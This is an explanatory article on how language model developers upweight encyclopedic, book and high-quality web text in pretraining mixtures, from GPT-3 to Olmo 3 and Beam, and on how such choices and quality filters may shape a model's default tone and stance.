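# Upweighting Encyclopedic and Educational Text in Language Model Pretraining

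## What upweighting does and how its effects are measured

Upweighting a source or kind of text means giving it a larger share of a language model's training than it has of the available text. Developers most often upweight Wikipedia, books, textbooks and web pages that resemble teaching material. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that people expect such text to be better because it has probably been edited. "Better" here mostly means that training on the text improves a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A separate question is whether upweighting also changes a model's default writing style or the positions it tends to take on moral questions.

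### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts it to give more probability to the token that came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a predictor on a very large corpus. Much of the corpus usually comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that held around 250 billion pages when Albalak and colleagues wrote. The raw web is text from such an archive before anyone selects it for quality.

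Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. For example, it completes a half-written recipe or follows a forum complaint with a reply. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a base model as a mixture over the many people who wrote its training text. The prompt makes some of those writers more likely and others less likely. Post-training then uses example answers and reward signals to turn the base model into an assistant, which loses much of this flexibility but has a single consistent voice. Upweighting in pretraining changes the base model, so its effects reach the public only if they persist through post-training.

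### Three ways to upweight

The simplest way to give encyclopedias more weight is to train the model on them several times. Another is to remove much of the other training data. A developer can also have an existing model write new text in an encyclopedic style, or rewrite ordinary web pages in that style.

Albalak and colleagues describe both repeating and discarding as assigning each document a whole number. Zero drops the document, one keeps it, and any higher number repeats it. Filtering uses only zeros and ones, while mixing also uses higher numbers and usually applies one setting to a whole source.

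A source's mixture weight is its share of the training tokens, and its natural share is its share of all the available text. An epoch is one full pass over the source.

*epochs of source i = (mixture weight of i × total training tokens) / size of source i*

*upweighting factor of source i = mixture weight of i / natural share of i*

If an encyclopedia has 5 billion tokens in a pool of 10 trillion, its natural share is 0.05%. In a training run of 1 trillion tokens, a mixture weight of 2% gives the encyclopedia 20 billion training tokens, which is 4 epochs and an upweighting factor of 40. The epoch count and the upweighting factor differ because the run uses only a tenth of the pool. An average page in the pool has a one in ten chance of appearing, so a single pass over the encyclopedia already gives it ten times its natural weight.

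The number of epochs over each source also grows with the length of the training run, which can't be seen from the weights alone. Albalak and colleagues describe a developer who chooses weights using a run of 50 billion tokens and then trains on 1 trillion. With the same weights, a source that the model sees once in the short run is repeated until the model has seen it 20 times in the long one.

This matters because text loses value with repetition. A common rule of thumb, from work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, holds that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. But in that work everything repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs in which a scarce source repeated while a generic one kept supplying new text. There the best number of repetitions, judged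 by how well the model predicted the scarce kind of text, rose as high as 15 to 20. Their models were small, at 101 to 805 million parameters. In the law they fitted, a source of *D* unique tokens is worth this much after *r* epochs:

*D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))*

Here *r₁* is a constant estimated from the runs. The first few passes count almost in full, and the total never exceeds (1 + *r₁*) × *D*, no matter how many passes follow. Published mixtures repeat data less than these results would allow. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a dataset of openly licensed text, aims for at most six repetitions over 1 trillion tokens, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, limits its best web pages to seven repetitions.

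Filtering changes each source's share of the training data without repeating any text. If an encyclopedia makes up 1% of a pool and a filter discards 80% of everything else, the encyclopedia's share rises to about 4.8%. The filter is often a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their similarity to some trusted text, so web pages that resemble an encyclopedia gain weight along with the real one. A very strict filter leaves so little text that training has to repeat it. In one of Sedova and colleagues' experiments, after 30 billion tokens of training, a model that drew on the top 1% of web pages had a prediction error of 2.80 on the reference text, compared with 2.33 for one that drew on roughly the top 10%.

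Writing new text removes the limit on supply, and rewriting existing pages can change their style without changing their subject. Rewriting may also introduce patterns from the model that does it. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages from two web datasets, C4 and FineWeb. A small classifier could tell the original datasets apart 87.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 83.2% after a sentence-by-sentence rewrite and to 66.0% after a freer rewrite that also avoided lists and paragraph breaks. Rewriting therefore made the pages more alike, though much of the change came from the loss of formatting.

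However a developer chooses the shares, they add up to 100%, so giving encyclopedic text a larger share leaves less for other text. Albalak and colleagues warn that a model can get worse on the kinds of text whose shares shrink.

### Register

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as an encyclopedia article, a recipe, a sermon or a forum discussion. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large English web corpus that an automatic classifier had sorted by register. The corpus held about 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites, 545 billion of news and blogs, 421 billion of advertising, 416 billion of opinion (including reviews and religious sermons) and 314 billion of forum discussion.

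An invented example shows what differs from one register to another. An encyclopedia entry on feeding bread to ducks might run:

> Visitors to urban parks commonly feed bread to ducks. Bread is high in starch and low in protein, and a diet of mostly bread may lead to malnutrition. Some park authorities discourage the practice.

A textbook lesson:

Bread gives a duck mostly starch. A growing duckling also needs protein, so bread makes a poor meal, which is why some parks ask visitors to bring peas.

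And a forum post:

> ok I know everyone does it but PLEASE stop giving the ducks bread. my local pond is gross by august and they look terrible. maybe I'm wrong but I think peas are way better??

The facts hardly differ, but the entry has no "I" or "you", the lesson uses "you" and a "we" that includes teacher and pupil, and the post uses "I" and "my" throughout. The hedge in the entry is about the world ("may lead to malnutrition"), the one in the post is about the writer ("maybe I'm wrong"), and the lesson barely hedges. The entry reports disapproval from some park authorities, while the lesson presents disapproval as a conclusion about food and the post as a plea to all readers.

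Anyone tallying opinions would probably count all three passages as opposing bread. More encyclopedic text might therefore change how often a model states a position as its own without changing which position it favours.

### Why the default should move more than the range

A model's default tone is the style it writes in when the prompt specifies no style. Its range is the set of styles it can produce when prompted for them. There is a simple argument that reweighting should change the default much more than the range.

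The argument starts from a picture in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Each training document arises in two steps, first the draw of a hidden concept and then the draw of text that suits it, and a model that reads a prompt in effect infers the concept behind it. Let the concept be a register. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between two registers:

*odds of encyclopedia to forum, given the prompt = (weight of encyclopedia / weight of forum) × (probability of the prompt in an encyclopedia / probability of the prompt in a forum)*

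The developer controls the first ratio and the user controls the second. Suppose encyclopedic text makes up 1% of the training tokens and forum text 10%, and the developer raises the encyclopedic share to 5% by reducing sources other than these two. The table shows the result for three prompts, ignoring those other sources.

| Prompt | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of encyclopedic register, before and after |
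|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both | 1:10 | 1:2 | 9% and 33% |
| 1,000 times likelier in a forum | 1:10,000 | 1:2,000 | 0.01% and 0.05% |
| 1,000 times likelier in an encyclopedia | 100:1 | 500:1 | 99.0% and 99.8% |

Every row shows the same fivefold change in odds, but a reader would notice a difference only in the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the rule in logarithms, so the prior and the evidence add, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum into a probability. The same change in odds shifts the probability more for a neutral prompt because the curve is steep in the middle, where that prompt sits, and nearly flat at the ends.

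If a filter removes every forum page, the weight of forum text is zero, and no prompt can bring the forum register back. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) mention the illiterate writer as a persona that models cannot simulate, because the training data do not represent such people.

The prediction about defaults has some direct support. Mansour and Heckel took two base models with known training mixtures, one of four sources and one of seven, and had each write 2,048 passages with a single random token as the prompt. A classifier then assigned the passages to sources. The proportions roughly matched the training mixtures, with some confusion between two overlapping sets of web pages. The four-source model produced almost nothing resembling the scientific papers or question-and-answer pages missing from its training. The one-token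 prompt makes this a nearly pure test of a model's defaults, but it works only on base models, because a chat model responds by offering help.

To check the range, researchers can use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse its logarithm for 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of the company's code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

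Mansour and Heckel also trained small models on several web datasets and measured the models' perplexity on all of them. They trained one model on FineWeb, a lightly filtered web dataset, and another on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| General web pages (C4) | 34.2 | 43.5 |
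| Mixed sources, including Reddit, Twitter and code (Paloma) | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| Good and featured Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 44.6 | 45.4 |

In this case, hard filtering narrowed the range of text the models fit well, at least at 160 million parameters. It did not even improve their fit to Wikipedia, which is a reason to be careful about treating "educational" and "encyclopedic" as the same thing.

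The idealised argument assumes that a model weighs evidence perfectly, but Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in a prompt adds up less than proportionally as examples accumulate. The training mixture may therefore influence predictions after a long prompt more than Bayes' rule allows. The argument also treats a source's mixture weight as a measure of its influence, although a model learns less from the tenth pass over a source than from the first. Finally, it assigns each document to a single category, although Myntti and colleagues needed a hybrid class for pages that both instruct and inform.

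The formula also ignores that all registers in a real network share the same parameters, and this omission matters most for moral stance. The formula treats the content of each register as fixed, so adding encyclopedia text only makes encyclopedia-style output more frequent. With shared parameters, an opinion or turn of phrase that the model learned from encyclopedias can also appear in a reply that reads like a forum post, which the odds calculation would not predict.

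### Measuring tone and stance

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so it reveals little about what the model writes by default. Linguists measure tone by counting grammatical features in the model's own output. Douglas Biber's standard 1988 list has 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns. Features that tend to occur together form six dimensions, and the first runs from "involved" to "informational" writing. The forum post about ducks would fall towards the involved end and the encyclopedia entry towards the informational end.

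The prompt determines what such counts measure. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared the continuation with the real remainder, which tests a model's range, or whether it can keep up a style already on the page. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) described a situation and left the model to infer the fitting register. It compared seven post-trained models with human writers in five registers, and every model deviated from the human baseline. The nearest method for measuring defaults is in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), which samples sixteen models 16,000 times each with prompts that suggest no topic.

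All these designs need a human baseline, because human writing also drifts. In the English texts that Milička and colleagues used, the later part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the opening.

Researchers usually measure a model's stance on policy or morals by giving it statements and recording whether it agrees. To study personas such as the moral nihilist, Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 questions per persona, of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The persona would answer yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model that simply favored "Yes" would score 50%. A questionnaire on taxes or abortion needs the same balance. It also needs many phrasings of each item, because a model's answer may reverse when the wording changes.

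Base models make this harder because they tend not to follow instructions, which is the reason Nieth and colleagues give for excluding them. The tester instead has to write a text whose natural continuation is an answer, and that text already suggests a register.

Toxicity, meaning abusive, threatening or obscene language, is easier to score than moral stance but is a poor substitute for it. The common filters that Albalak and colleagues describe use lists of bad words and blocked web addresses, so they don't assess a text's argument. Such a filter would accept a polite essay in favour of debtors' prisons while rejecting a tenant's complaint about a cruel landlord because it contains swearing.

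Benchmark accuracy is an even less direct measure of how a model writes. Myntti and colleagues scored their models on nine standard benchmarks, which cover science exam questions, sentence completion and common sense about objects and people. A model that picks the right answer about anatomy might explain it formally or casually, and its score would be the same. The benchmarks also favor some registers over others. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of them rewards poetry, so a model trained on song lyrics was likely to do badly.

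## Repeating Wikipedia, books and high-scoring web pages, from GPT-3 to Olmo 3

### GPT-3 and the mixtures that followed it

In 2020 OpenAI published the training mixture of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources. The sizes, training shares and epochs below are OpenAI's, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Natural share | Share of training | Upweighting factor | Epochs |
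|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of GPT-3's training mix, an upweighting factor of 5. The reported 3.4 epochs imply a factor nearer 5.7 (3.4 epochs × 499 billion tokens available / 300 billion tokens of training), because OpenAI rounded its figures. Rounding does not explain why WebText2 is listed at 2.9 epochs when its 22% weight works out to 3.5. The Common Crawl pages had passed a quality filter before they entered the pool, so Wikipedia was upweighted relative to the raw web by much more than a factor of 5.

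Wikipedia and books account for only part of the upweighting in GPT-3's mixture. The two book collections together went from 13% of the pool to 16% of training. The share of WebText2 changed more, and it supplied about seven times as many tokens as Wikipedia. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes WebText2 as web pages behind Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma, the points Reddit users give each other. Much of the text that gained weight in GPT-3 was therefore included because Reddit users liked it, whether or not anyone had edited it.

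OpenAI said it chose the weights to sample the sources it considered better more often. It accepted a small amount of overfitting in exchange, meaning that the model starts to memorise text it sees repeatedly.

*The Pile* (2021), a public dataset of 22 sources, followed GPT-3's example and gave the same reason. Each pass over the dataset includes English Wikipedia three times. This only doubles Wikipedia's share, from 0.77% to 1.53%, because the dataset repeats many other sources too. Common Crawl's share fell from 27.5% to 18.1%. Wikipedia in 20 languages made up 4.5% of the training text for LLaMA (2023), the first of Meta's Llama models, and books made up another 4.5%. Training included a little more than two passes over each, and about one over most other text.

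DeepMind had a more mechanical reason for the weight it gave Wikipedia in its model Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes. The developers wanted one full pass over Wikipedia, which took 2% of the training tokens. They also fixed code at 3%, then compared seven ways of dividing the remainder and chose one with 30% books, 50% pages from DeepMind's own web crawl, 10% news and 10% from the C4 web dataset. This comparison tested how much weight to give books, but not Wikipedia, whose weight never varied. The developers also judged the mixtures partly by how well the model predicted Wikipedia articles, one of four measures, so they had already assumed that encyclopedic text was worth predicting well.

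### How much repetition a long run can take

The early mixtures all stayed within the rule of thumb of about four epochs, but longer runs force more repetition on small sources.

In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by comparing nine ways of weighting the sources in Dolma, a public dataset of 2.1 trillion tokens, 3.7 billion of them from Wikipedia. Their models had 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters and trained on at most 110 billion tokens. To imitate a run of 1.6 trillion tokens, they shrank every source in proportion so that the short run repeated each source as often as the long one would.

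The ranking of methods changed a great deal when the data had to repeat. Nearly equal weights for every source worked well when data were plentiful but badly under repetition, while weights close to each source's natural share did the opposite. The poor result for nearly equal weights is unsurprising because equal weights would give Wikipedia about 5% of training, which is more than 20 passes in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens.

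UniMax, which spreads weight as evenly as possible without exceeding a maximum number of epochs for any source, was the best of the nine in both settings. With a limit of two epochs, Wikipedia would get 0.46% of the long run, about 2.6 times its natural share. UniMax ignores quality and raises Wikipedia's share only because Wikipedia is small. It still beat the hand-set weights of OLMo 1.7, an earlier open model whose developers had doubled Wikipedia's weight and halved Common Crawl's.

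Some of the benefit that people attribute to Wikipedia's careful editing may therefore come from variety. Variety probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, since Held and colleagues improved on UniMax by adding estimates of how useful each source was. They judged usefulness by how well a model predicted correct answers in coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge, so their results don't show whether any of these mixtures changed how the models write.

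### Why Wikipedia's separate share shrank

By late 2025 the extra weight had almost disappeared from at least one prominent mixture. The next table compares Wikipedia's weight in the early mixtures with its weight in Olmo 3's. The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3 and published all of its training data. The shares for The Pile and LLaMA are based on file sizes, and the Olmo 3 figures include Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks.

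| Mixture | Natural share | Share of training | Upweighting factor | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2021) | 0.77% | 1.53% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.040% | 0.042% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Olmo 3's pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens contains 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The developers had 3.69 billion available and used about 4.2 million of the 6.7 million documents, so the mixture leaves out roughly a third of them in this form.

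Part of the explanation is that training runs have grown about twentyfold since GPT-3, while Wikipedia has not. To give Wikipedia the 3% share it had in GPT-3's training, the Olmo team would have had to repeat it 48 times. Even seven passes, the most the team allows for its best web pages, would bring its share to only 0.44%. *Olmo 3* states a general policy that a source too small to affect a run of trillions of tokens is better saved for a later stage.

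But size can't explain why the team didn't complete even one pass. A likely reason is that filtered web text now provides much of the same benefit. Jeffrey Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 in DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for methods of selecting training text. They replaced a third of each of several web datasets with the kinds of sources LLaMA had used, namely Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. This raised benchmark scores for the more weakly filtered datasets but lowered them for DCLM's own dataset, which had been filtered with a strong quality classifier.

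Replacing some web text with curated sources can therefore do harm if the web text is good enough. The test does not isolate the effect of Wikipedia, which was only one part of the added third. Like other benchmark results, it also provides little information about style.

Olmo 3 still repeats some small sources, giving technical text the kind of boost that Wikipedia had in GPT-3. Training made about 4.5 passes over 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, for a total of 152 billion tokens, which raised their share of the data to seven times its natural level. It also made about three passes over code and more than two over scientific papers from arXiv.

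### How Olmo 3 chooses web pages

Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, so their selection affects the model far more than the encyclopedia does. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed spam, very short pages, repetitive text and languages other than English, leaving 38.7 billion documents. Two-thirds of those were exact copies. After removing copies and near-copies, they had 9.7 billion.

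Repetition is already common in raw web data, where the number of copies of a page depends on how often people copy it or a crawler revisits it. The Olmo team removed these duplicates so that it could instead repeat mainly the pages it considered good.

To choose those pages, the team sorted every page into one of 24 topics and scored its quality with a classifier trained on examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, which consists mainly of AI-written answers to instructions; ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum; and two collections of chatbot conversations. The ordinary examples came from a lightly filtered web crawl.

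None of the good examples came from an encyclopedia. A page scores high if it resembles an answer to a question, and such text is often informal and addressed to the reader. If repeating these pages changes the model's default tone, the model is more likely to sound like someone explaining patiently than like a Wikipedia article.

#### Choosing the topics

The team set the share of each topic by experiment. It trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, giving every model a different random mixture centred on the natural shares. It used about five times as many models as there were categories to weigh. For each benchmark task, the team then fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from its mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The search excluded mixtures that would repeat any category more than about four to seven times.

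The winning mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. In a test with models of 1 billion parameters, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte compared with natural shares. Bits per byte, like perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text, in this case the benchmark tasks, so lower is better. Scores worsened on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. The 24 topics include "Politics" and "Religion", so choosing a mixture by benchmark scores alone also determines how much political and religious text the model is trained on.

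The choice of benchmarks makes a difference. The team used the same method to find mixtures tuned for question answering, mathematics or code, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture.

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
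| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Balanced across all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

The balanced mixture beats natural shares on every measure, but on question answering it does worse than all three specialised mixtures. Its gain there is about half that of the mixture tuned for question answering. General factual prose should help question answering more than any other ability, so a developer with different priorities might well have chosen a more bookish set of pages.

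#### Repeating the best pages

Topic shares say nothing about which pages to use within a topic. The usual approach is a flat filter, which keeps everything above some quality score and weights it equally. *Olmo 3* uses a curve instead. Let *x* be a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The number of times the page appears in training is

*f(x) = 0, if x is below 0.4*

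*f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)), if x is 0.4 or more*

The team dropped the bottom 40%, and above that point the number of copies rises faster and faster with quality. For each topic, they solved for *C*, *p* and *λ* so that the area under the curve equals the number of tokens wanted divided by the number available, and the best group of pages appears at most seven times on average.

Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture needs 150 billion from it. The area under the curve must then be 1.5. If the best 5% of pages appear seven times, they supply 35 billion tokens, so their share of the topic rises from 5% to 23%.

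The team compared this curve with flat filters, again using models of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For each filter, they repeated the pages it kept as many times as a run of 4.51 trillion tokens would require.

| Selection of web pages | Repetitions | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
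| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality curve | up to 7 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve scores highest in every column. Among the flat filters, question answering is best at the top 30% and clearly worst at the top 5%, where the model sees the same pages 11 times. Mathematics, however, is best with the strictest filter. The number of repetitions at which text stops being useful probably depends on the ability a developer tests and on what the repeated text displaces.

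The size of the curve's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In a further experiment with models of the same size, the curve alone scored 1.022 on question answering, 0.821 on mathematics and 0.809 on code, well short of the figures above. Topic mixing alone scored 1.005, 0.778 and 0.872. Both were used because together they gave the best result on all three, at 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783.

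### Wikipedia as quiz material

After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller mixture with more text that developers consider especially valuable. This stage was supposed to give small sources more weight. *The Common Pile v0.1*, for example, repeats open-access books and open textbooks twice in the last 37.7 billion tokens of training for its model Comma, while using only 30% of its web pages. Books alone make up 16% of that stage.

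Olmo 3's midtraining mixture includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote from Wikipedia passages. These make up 3% of the mixture, which has no separate entry for ordinary Wikipedia articles. Another 5.9% comes from Reddit. The team chose academically relevant forums and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. Web pages account for about 27% of the mixture, code for 20%, mathematics for 19% and worked reasoning for 8%.

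Before including a dataset, the team usually ran a small trial. They continued training one model on an even mix of the new data and web text, and compared it with a model that continued training on web text alone. The Wikipedia questions raised scores on a group of question-answering benchmarks by nearly 2 points, mostly on reading comprehension tests. The Reddit questions added about 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

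Encyclopedias and forums differ greatly in tone, but by this stage the model trains on both in the form of exam questions. The conversion preserves their facts better than their style, so knowing how much Wikipedia or Reddit a model trained on no longer helps much in predicting how it is likely to write.

### Beam and its measure of good web writing

Reflection AI, an open-model developer, used the Olmo team's quality curve for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 35% of those tokens came from English web pages, 35% from code, 24% from science and technical text, and 5% from web pages in other languages. The breakdown does not list Wikipedia separately. For Wikipedia to supply 3% of the tokens, the model would have to train on it nearly 200 times.

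Reflection was much more cautious about repetition than the Olmo team. It divided English web pages into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best in the smallest runs, and keeping the top six worked best in the largest. Because Beam would be larger than any of these runs, Reflection kept nine tiers. Pages appeared 1.5 times on average, and the best ones about twice. This schedule needed roughly 10% less compute than equal weighting of the same tiers to reach the same prediction error. Like Held and colleagues, Reflection shrank its sources in the smaller runs so that they repeated as often as in the final one.

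The English pages first went through filtering, starting at 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, simple rules left 15 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion.

#### What the simple rules reward

An appendix to the Beam report lists the signals the rules can use, including a page's length, its average word length, the share of words in capitals, the share of lines that end in an ellipsis, the amount of repeated phrasing, the number of words from a blocklist, and the share of very common words such as "the" and "of". The list defines each signal but gives no thresholds.

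Reflection found the cut-offs by search. A language model first scored thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4, following a handwritten prompt for each subject area. The developers then looked for rules that raised the average score while discarding as little text as possible:

*efficiency of a rule = (average score of what remains − average score before) / share of tokens removed*

A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average score from 1.5 to 1.7 has an efficiency of 1, while removing pages at random has an efficiency of about 0. People read samples of the text that each promising rule would remove before accepting the rule.

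Signals like these mostly favour connected prose in full sentences with ordinary grammar, without long runs of capitals, repeated slogans or menus. The main exception is the blocklist, which depends on a page's vocabulary. No signal on the list specifically counts first-person pronouns, hedges or expressions of opinion, so a well-punctuated complaint could pass as easily as an encyclopedia entry on the same subject.

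#### What the classifier rewards

The quality classifier makes finer distinctions. Reflection trained it on several hundred thousand pages that a language model had labelled good or bad, including extra examples of rare kinds of page. Reflection then compared it with DCLM's classifier and the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages by educational value.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection |
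|---|---|---|---|
| Separating pages the judge would keep from the rest | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.949 |
| Separating good from bad among hand-picked difficult pages | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with a ranking from pairwise comparisons | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.878 |

In the first two rows, the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third row gives a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation.

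Reflection's classifier had an advantage in the first row because it learned from the same judge's labels. The second row is more informative because people chose its pages to expose particular mistakes. Some were well-written pages on taboo subjects, which suggests that Reflection wanted to reward good writing whatever its topic. In the second row, the educational classifier was barely better than chance, so writing that Reflection considers good evidently differs from writing that is useful for teaching.

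Reflection's preference was also useful in practice. With the same repetition schedule, its classifier made training 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's did, measured by how well the models predicted general web text. A model does well on this measure by fitting the web's ordinary range of writing, so favouring one formal register over all the others would do little to improve a classifier's result.

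## The GPT-3 quality filter tested on school newspapers

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was much cruder than Reflection's. It compared the words on a web page with the words in books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Researchers have since rebuilt it to find out whose writing it keeps.

### How the filter chose pages

Common Crawl was large enough to train GPT-3 without repeating any text, but OpenAI had found that lightly filtered versions of it tended to be worse than curated collections. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the filter OpenAI built in response in an appendix. OpenAI took examples of good text from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of online books, and examples of ordinary text from unfiltered Common Crawl. It then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

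The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. It multiplied each count by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 1. It did not use word order, so shuffling an essay's words into nonsense would have left its score unchanged.

A high score does not simply mean that a page resembles a book or an encyclopedia. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a perfect classifier of this type, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary examples, would compute

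*score = probability of the page in the reference text / (its probability in the reference text + its probability in the ordinary web)*

A page can therefore score well because it is unlike the average web page. In experiments with other reference texts, stricter filtering usually raised benchmark scores, but past some point it often made models worse at predicting the reference text itself.

OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With OpenAI's setting of 9, the rule works out to

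*chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹*

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, with a few unusual ones. Common Crawl shrank from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, and Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the discarded share at about 98.7%. Other classifiers discard less under the same rule. *The Pile* reports that a setting of 9 would have kept 6% of its pages, so its developers chose 3, which kept 24%, to get the amount of text they needed.

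OpenAI reported only one piece of evidence that the filter worked, which was that it lowered prediction error on a range of text samples from outside the training data.

### Whose articles score high

OpenAI released neither the classifier nor its training data, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built their own version. They took good examples from books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, and ordinary examples from Common Crawl. The copy separates the two groups well, with an F1 score of 90.4%. F1 combines the share of good examples a classifier finds with the share of its "good" labels that are correct. The copy may still disagree with OpenAI's original about individual pages.

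The researchers ran their copy of the GPT-3 quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. These papers suit the test because the writers are about the same age and write in the same genre, but their schools are in very different places.

Gururangan and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an opinion piece changes the filter's score. The last column below applies OpenAI's selection rule to an article that would otherwise score 50 out of 100 and have a 2.6% chance of selection.

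| Feature of the article | Change in score (points out of 100) | Resulting chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uses first or second person | about −5 | 1.9% |
| Twice as long | about +9 | 4.5% |
| About an election rather than food | about +35 | 28% |

The filter penalizes "I" and "you", favoring impersonal prose as expected. This is the result most closely related to tone, but the effect of topic is seven times as large. A chatty column about an election would usually score far above an impersonal review of the cafeteria. Topic, length and the use of "I" and "you" together explain only about 34% of the variation in scores.

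A second regression related scores to the schools and their surroundings. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. These variables explain about 14% of the variation in scores. They describe a neighbourhood rather than the student who wrote the article, which probably obscures any link with the writer's own background. Differences in topic may also explain some of the association. If students in richer suburbs write more about national politics and students in rural schools write more about local events, a filter that rewards election coverage will score the suburban articles higher even if both groups write equally well.

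### Checks against other measures of quality

Gururangan and colleagues also asked whether the filter's scores agree with other judgements of good writing.

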